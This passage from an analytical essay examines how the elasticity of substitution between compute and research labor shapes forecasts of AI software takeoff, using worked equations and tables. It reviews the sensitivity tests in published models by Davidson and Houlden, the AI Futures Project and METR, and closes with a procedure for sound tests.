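A modeler who has chosen a ρ, and perhaps a path for it, still needs to know whether the choice changes the forecast. Whitfill and Wu settle this only for whether software on fixed chips grows explosively, meaning that it would become infinite in a finite time if the equations held forever. Their answer changes abruptly at σ = 1.

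### The conditions for an explosion

Start from the idea production equation with the penalty λ for duplicated work, S' = S^(1−β) · Y^λ. Set K = 1 and let labor equal software, so L = S. (Human researchers drop out of the calculation because AI labor soon dwarfs theirs.) Once S is large, the equation takes the form

S' = c · S^(1+g)

where c is a constant. If g is positive, each doubling takes less time than the last, and software that starts at 1 becomes infinite after 1/(c·g) units of time. If g is zero, growth is exponential. If g is negative, the percentage growth rate keeps falling. The elasticity determines g through its effect on research effort:

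| σ | Research effort once labor is abundant | g | Explosion if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Stays at the ceiling | −β | β is below 0 |
| 1 | Grows as S^(1−α) | λ(1−α) − β | β is below λ(1−α) |
| Above 1 | Grows in proportion to S | λ − β | β is below λ |

The median settings in Davidson and Houlden correspond to λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. At σ = 1, their model explodes if β is below 0.3, so these settings produce an explosion by a narrow margin until software nears its limits. The margin would be comfortable if σ were above 1, but there would be no explosion if it were below 1.

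These conditions only describe what happens eventually, which can be a very long way off, so knowing whether the elasticity is above or below 1 helps little in predicting the next few years. With ρ = −0.01 (σ = 0.99), α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and λ = 1, the table's conditions rule out an explosion, yet progress keeps accelerating until software has improved about 10^37-fold, far beyond any proposed limit. Conversely, with ρ = 0.1 and β = 0.7 the conditions imply an explosion, but growth first slows to 44% of its starting rate and speeds up again only after software has improved about 4,800-fold.

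The conditions also assume that better software leaves the supply of experiments unchanged. There could instead be two kinds of software progress, one that reduces the compute needed to run AI workers and one that reduces the compute needed for experiments, each with its own β. If AI workers and experiments are complements, research effort is limited by whichever input grows more slowly, so an explosion requires both values of β to be below λ (leaving aside the implausible case in which ideas get easier to find). If they are substitutes, only one β needs to be below λ. The elasticity therefore affects whether there is an explosion only when one kind of progress could sustain one and the other could not.

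For example, suppose β is 0.4 for worker efficiency and 0.8 for experiment efficiency, with λ = 1, α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4. When labor has grown 1,000-fold, the same chips can run 72 times as many experiments, and research effort has risen 193-fold. Without the extra experiments, it would have risen only 4.9-fold. If the second β were 1.2, experiments would become the lasting bottleneck and the explosion would fail.

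The *Takeoff speeds report* makes a related argument by counting experiments. If each doubling of efficiency halves the compute an experiment needs, a lab with fixed chips can keep doubling efficiency at the same pace even when each doubling takes twice as many experiments as the last. Davidson thinks the number of experiments per doubling is unlikely to grow faster than that for pure efficiency gains. Keeping up the pace is more likely to be a problem for capability gains, since experiments on more capable systems can need more compute. If only near-frontier experiments count, the efficiency gains cancel out and the original conditions still apply.

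### Timing a takeoff at three elasticities

For a forecast in calendar time, a modeler has to integrate. The time software takes to grow from 1 to S is

t = ∫ ds / (s^(1−β) · Y(s)), from s = 1 to s = S

Let K = 1, L = S, α = 0.5, β = 0.5 and λ = 1, so that S' = S^0.5 · Y. Under Cobb-Douglas, Y is S^0.5, which makes S' = S and t = ln S. This is the borderline case in the table above, where every doubling takes equally long. With a negative ρ the integral becomes

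t = ∫ s^(−0.5) · [0.5 + 0.5s^ρ]^(−1/ρ) ds

For ρ = −0.5 it has a simple solution, t = ½(√S − 1/√S + ln S). The results for three milestones are:

| ρ | Software × 10 | Software × 1,000 | Software × 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| −0.2 | 2.4 | 10.7 | 45.1 |
| −0.5 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 163.9 |

All three runs start at the same speed. If software doubles every three months at the start, as Davidson and Houlden assume it has done recently, one unit of time is 4.3 months. The lab then reaches the tenfold milestone in 10 to 11 months whatever the value of ρ. It reaches the thousandfold milestone after 2.5 years at ρ = 0 and after 6.9 years at ρ = −0.5. The last milestone takes between 4 and 59 years, depending on ρ.

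The early agreement is a property of the CES function. Near the normalization point, with K = 1,

ln Y ≈ (1−α) ln L + ½ρα(1−α)(ln L)²

The first term doesn't contain ρ. The second term grows with the square of the logarithm of labor, so it starts out negligible and becomes large as labor grows. With ρ = −0.2 and α = 0.5, the second term lowers research effort by 12% once labor has grown tenfold and by about 70% once it has grown a thousandfold.

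Labs are still in the early part of this curve. METR cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which a lab's speed rises with its researchers' speed to the power 0.55. Researchers who get 2.83 times as much done would then make the lab 1.77 times as fast. A CES function with the same weights and ρ = −0.4 gives 1.68. Nobody can measure a lab's speed precisely enough to detect the difference, so modelers can't use today's speed-ups to choose ρ.

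β matters on a similar scale. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts the time to the last milestone from 11.5 to 4.5 units at ρ = 0, and from 163.9 to 28.1 at ρ = −0.5. A test that varies only ρ will give a different answer depending on the β it happens to hold fixed.

### Switching to easier substitution after a lag

Suppose Davidson is right about the long run, and ρ rises from −0.5 to 0 once the lab has reorganized its research. If the function stays anchored at the starting mix of compute and labor, the delay to any milestone is at most the time the lab takes to reorganize.

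When the switch comes, software is at some level above 1. From then on it grows exactly as it would from that level in a run with ρ = 0 throughout, because research effort depends only on the current level of software. The ρ = 0 run reached that level earlier, but not before time zero. So the lagging run trails it by at most the time before the switch, and usually by less, since software also improved during the lag.

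| Lag before ρ rises to 0 | Software at the switch | Time to × 100,000 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 11.9 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 64 | 13.4 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 333 | 17.7 | 6.2 |
| ρ never rises | – | 163.9 | 152.4 |

This is the best argument for Davidson's shortcut of using the long-run value from the start. Even a lag of 12 units (about four years at the conversion above) delays the last milestone by only about two units. Whether ρ rises at all matters far more than how long the lag is.

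The bound takes the lag as given, but a low ρ lengthens the lag if the lab has to find its new methods through research. The bound also assumes that the reorganized lab fully uses the labor it already has.

That second assumption fails if the modeler re-anchors the function at the switch. With a lag of 6 units, labor's share has fallen to 11% by the switch, and re-anchoring holds it at that level. The lab then needs 113 units instead of 13.4 to reach the last milestone.

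### When labor arrives all at once

In the runs so far, labor starts at the level the lab was built for and grows along with software. But under full automation, a company may be able to deploy an enormous AI workforce as soon as it has a model that can do the job. A run can represent this by keeping the human lab as the normalization point and setting L = 1,000 · S, so labor jumps a thousandfold on the first day.

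| ρ | Research effort on the first day | Software × 10 | Software × 1,000 | Software × 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| −0.2 | 10.4 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 24.2 |
| −0.5 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 15.4 | 157.8 |

With the influx, the choice of ρ matters immediately. The slowest run takes 15 times as long as the fastest to reach the tenfold milestone, compared with only 12% longer without the influx. If the human lab doubles its software every three months, the fastest run takes ten days and the slowest takes nearly five months.

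The influx of workers cuts the time to the last milestone by a factor of 32 at ρ = 0, but by only about 4% at ρ = −0.5. At ρ = −0.5, the lab would spend most of that time near its ceiling even without the extra workers, who only help it get there faster.

A lag also matters more here, because the whole takeoff at ρ = 0 lasts only about seven weeks. The delay is still no longer than the lag, but if ρ stays at −0.5 for the first six weeks and then rises to 0, the takeoff lasts about twelve weeks. Whether a lab needs days or months to reorganize can therefore be the main influence on how long such a short takeoff lasts, though it makes little difference to a takeoff that lasts years.

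### What the published tests found

None of the published models has been tested for how much its predicted takeoff depends on the elasticity. Some vary a related parameter, and others vary everything except the elasticity.

In the AI Futures Model, the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI research taste improves with effective compute. Six other inputs can also stretch that time beyond 6.5 years. Two of them, how fast research would go with unlimited coding labor and how much it would slow with a tenth of the experiment compute, are the judgments that set ρ and α. If only taste improved, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the AI Futures Project's median case. In 17% of simulations, each doubling would take less than about 70% as long as the last, which is at least as aggressive as the project's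 earlier *AI 2027* model.

The earlier model counted only labor as an input to software progress. Adding experiment compute as a second input moved the forecast date for a superhuman coder back by about one year, out of a total shift of about five years.

The model doesn't let labs move toward research that needs less compute. Lifland gives this omission as one of the two main reasons for expecting a faster takeoff than the model does. The other is that the model leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. Lifland raises the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of full coding automation from 43% to 60%. Most of that increase seems to come from hardware and the economy, so the allowance for easier substitution is probably small. But it is the closest any of these forecasts comes to including a rising elasticity.

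Kwa's simpler model for METR varies labor's share but not ρ. The share has only a modest effect on the date when AI has automated 99% of AI research. Higher values of β and slower automation delay that date the most. Kwa's explanation is that labor and compute both grow quickly, so their relative weights don't matter much.

The same reasoning suggests that ρ would have little effect before that date. In Kwa's inputs, compute grows roughly 200-fold between January 2026 and mid-2032. Human labor on each task that people still do grows roughly 550- to 850-fold, mostly because people concentrate on fewer tasks, so it outgrows compute by a factor of only about three or four. With α = 0.5 and a fourfold imbalance, even ρ = −0.4 would lower research effort by 9%. The imbalance is larger in Kwa's fastest runs, so ρ would matter more in those.

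This protection doesn't last. Kwa assumes that AI never automates the last of the work. Going from 99% to 99.99% automation would multiply human labor per remaining task by another factor of 100, perhaps before compute had grown to match.

Davidson tested the Full Takeoff Model by moving each parameter from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed, and ranked the seven that mattered most for takeoff speed. The parameter for how far unautomated cognitive tasks hold back research came sixth. The compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks came first, and how much less compute is needed for AI that can do 20% of them came second. The penalty for parallel research and the returns to software research also ranked higher. The summary gives no effect sizes for individual parameters, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the exercise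 a "superficial sensitivity analysis." The sixth-ranked parameter concerns substitution between tasks, so its rank doesn't show how much substitution between research labor and compute matters.

Another of Davidson's tests puts a rough limit on how much stricter task bottlenecks could slow this model down. The *Takeoff speeds report* compares five scenarios with and without the effects of AI automation:

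| Scenario | Years with automation | Years without |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 |
| Medium timelines, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Long timelines, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 |
| Medium timelines, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Medium timelines, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 |

Task bottlenecks affect takeoff by limiting how much automation helps. Even if they were so strict that AI added nothing, the medium best-guess takeoff would lengthen from 5 years to 14, a factor of 2.8. In the Monte Carlo simulation, which varies all the parameters, takeoff ranges from 0.8 years at the 10th percentile to 12.5 at the 90th, a factor of about 16. Most of that spread must therefore come from parameters other than the strictness of the bottlenecks.

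Compute for experiments could become the main constraint after full automation, and Davidson estimates its effect by judgment instead of simulation. Davidson estimates that experiment bottlenecks lower the returns to software research from 3 doublings of software per doubling of research input to 2. They also lower the chance of a software explosion from about 85% to about 70%, and its likely size from about five orders of magnitude to two or three. A Cobb-Douglas function with a compute weight of one third would give the same cut in returns. The cut in size is closer to what a CES function would give if compute and research labor were complements, where an explosion starts normally and then fades. Davidson would be surprised if a shortage of experiments prevented an explosion in its early stages, but not if it ended one after a couple of orders of magnitude.

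A test of σ would be most useful for Davidson and Houlden's model, but they never vary it, even though they describe σ = 1 as an important assumption. They run the model with initial speed-ups of 2, 8 and 32, with returns to research of 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4, and with software 7, 10.5 and 14 years of progress away from its limits. In the full set of simulations, 57% compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and 18% compress at least ten. These percentages don't reflect uncertainty about σ, but they do allow for scarce compute. Accounting for fixed experiment compute lowers the estimated returns to research from about 4 to about 3, and further adjustments bring the median down to 1.2. Without the compute adjustment, the median would have been about 1.6.

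The wide range for the initial speed-up captures only one effect of a low ρ, a smaller initial speed-up. It leaves out the lower returns to research. By the paper's formula, 30 copies of each researcher at 30 times human speed should make software progress 15 times as fast, but the paper uses a more cautious median of 8. If complementarity explains the difference, an 8-fold speed-up with α = 0.5 implies ρ = −0.18. At that ρ, adding the AI workers immediately cuts labor's share from 50% to 27%, which lowers the returns to research from 1.2 to about 0.66, so progress would slow down from the first day instead of accelerating.

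Davidson and Houlden chose 8 because earlier AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements, not because compute is scarce. Still, anyone who lowers the initial speed-up to account for scarce compute should also lower the returns. Davidson and Houlden's simulation draws the two independently.

### When two effects of σ cancel

A test can also make the elasticity seem unimportant because of what it holds fixed. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* is an interactive chart of how much more a researcher at Anthropic gets done with coding agents. It holds fixed an increase that Anthropic had reported, with contributors merging eight times as much code per day as before. METR models total output as a function of coding and other work, and under Cobb-Douglas the eightfold increase makes total output 2.83 times as high. If researchers divide their time optimally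 between the two, the estimate stays within 3% of that for any σ from 0.5 to 2.

The stability comes from two opposing effects. If coding and other work are complements, extra code is worth less, but researchers also spend less of their time coding. For them to produce eight times the code, AI must have greatly increased their output per hour, which leaves them more time for other work. If the two are substitutes, extra code is worth more, but part of the increase comes from researchers spending more hours coding, so AI must have raised their output per hour by less.

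| σ | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

METR shows that the cancellation is nearly exact because 8 happens to be close to e², or 7.39. It can disappear for other increases in code output. If code output rose 100-fold, the same equations would put total output at 3.8 times its old level with σ = 0.5, 10 times with σ = 1 and 26 times with σ = 2. The cancellation also disappears if we know the speed-up per hour instead of the rise in code output. An hourly speed-up of 8 would put total output at 2.2 times its old level with σ = 0.5 and 4.5 times with σ = 2.

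The chart is a fair test of a narrow question. It also shows that different values of σ imply very different divisions of researchers' working time, so records of how they spend that time could rule out some values. METR considers it implausible that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which counts against a σ as low as 0.3. Labs' spending on compute can be used in a similar way to check the ρ in a takeoff model.

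### A procedure for a sound test

Changing ρ alone while everything else stays at its median is the easiest test to run, and it can mislead in either direction. A better one takes five steps:

1. Choose pairs of ρ and α that fit the same beliefs about a lab, such as how fast it would be with unlimited labor and how slow with a tenth of its compute.
2. For each pair, refit β to past progress.
3. Add a lag and a long-run value of ρ, and include runs in which ρ never rises. Keep the function anchored at today's lab.
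4. Run each combination twice, once with labor growing gradually and once with a sudden influx.
5. Report the time to several milestones separately, along with the share of runs that miss each one within the period of interest.

Refitting β in the second step is easy to forget. Under Cobb-Douglas, steady progress means β equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of software. Suppose research compute has been doubling twice a year, labor once a year, and software three times a year. With α = 0.5, research effort doubles 1.5 times a year, so β is 0.5. With α = 0.7, it doubles 1.7 times a year, so β is 0.57. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 lengthens the time to a 100,000-fold improvement from 11.5 units to 45 if β stays at 0.5, and to 77 if β is refitted.

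The next table applies part of the procedure to the gradual example. It keeps β at 0.5 and combines the values of ρ, α and the lag with one another, instead of matching them to beliefs, so that their effects are easy to see.

| α | ρ | Software × 10 | Software × 1,000 | Software × 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5, rising to 0 after 6 units | 2.6 | 8.8 | 13.4 |
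| 0.5 | −0.2 | 2.4 | 10.7 | 45.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 163.9 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 2.9 | 14.9 | 45.0 |
| 0.7 | −0.5, rising to 0 after 6 units | 3.2 | 16.0 | 46.1 |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 22.4 | 150.4 |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | 3.2 | 33.1 | 313.9 |

Raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 under Cobb-Douglas delays the last milestone as much as lowering ρ from 0 to −0.2 does at α = 0.5. For the first milestone, α matters more than ρ. Reporting only one milestone could therefore mislead a modeler, since the elasticity would seem to matter little for the time to a tenfold improvement but more than almost anything else for the last milestone.
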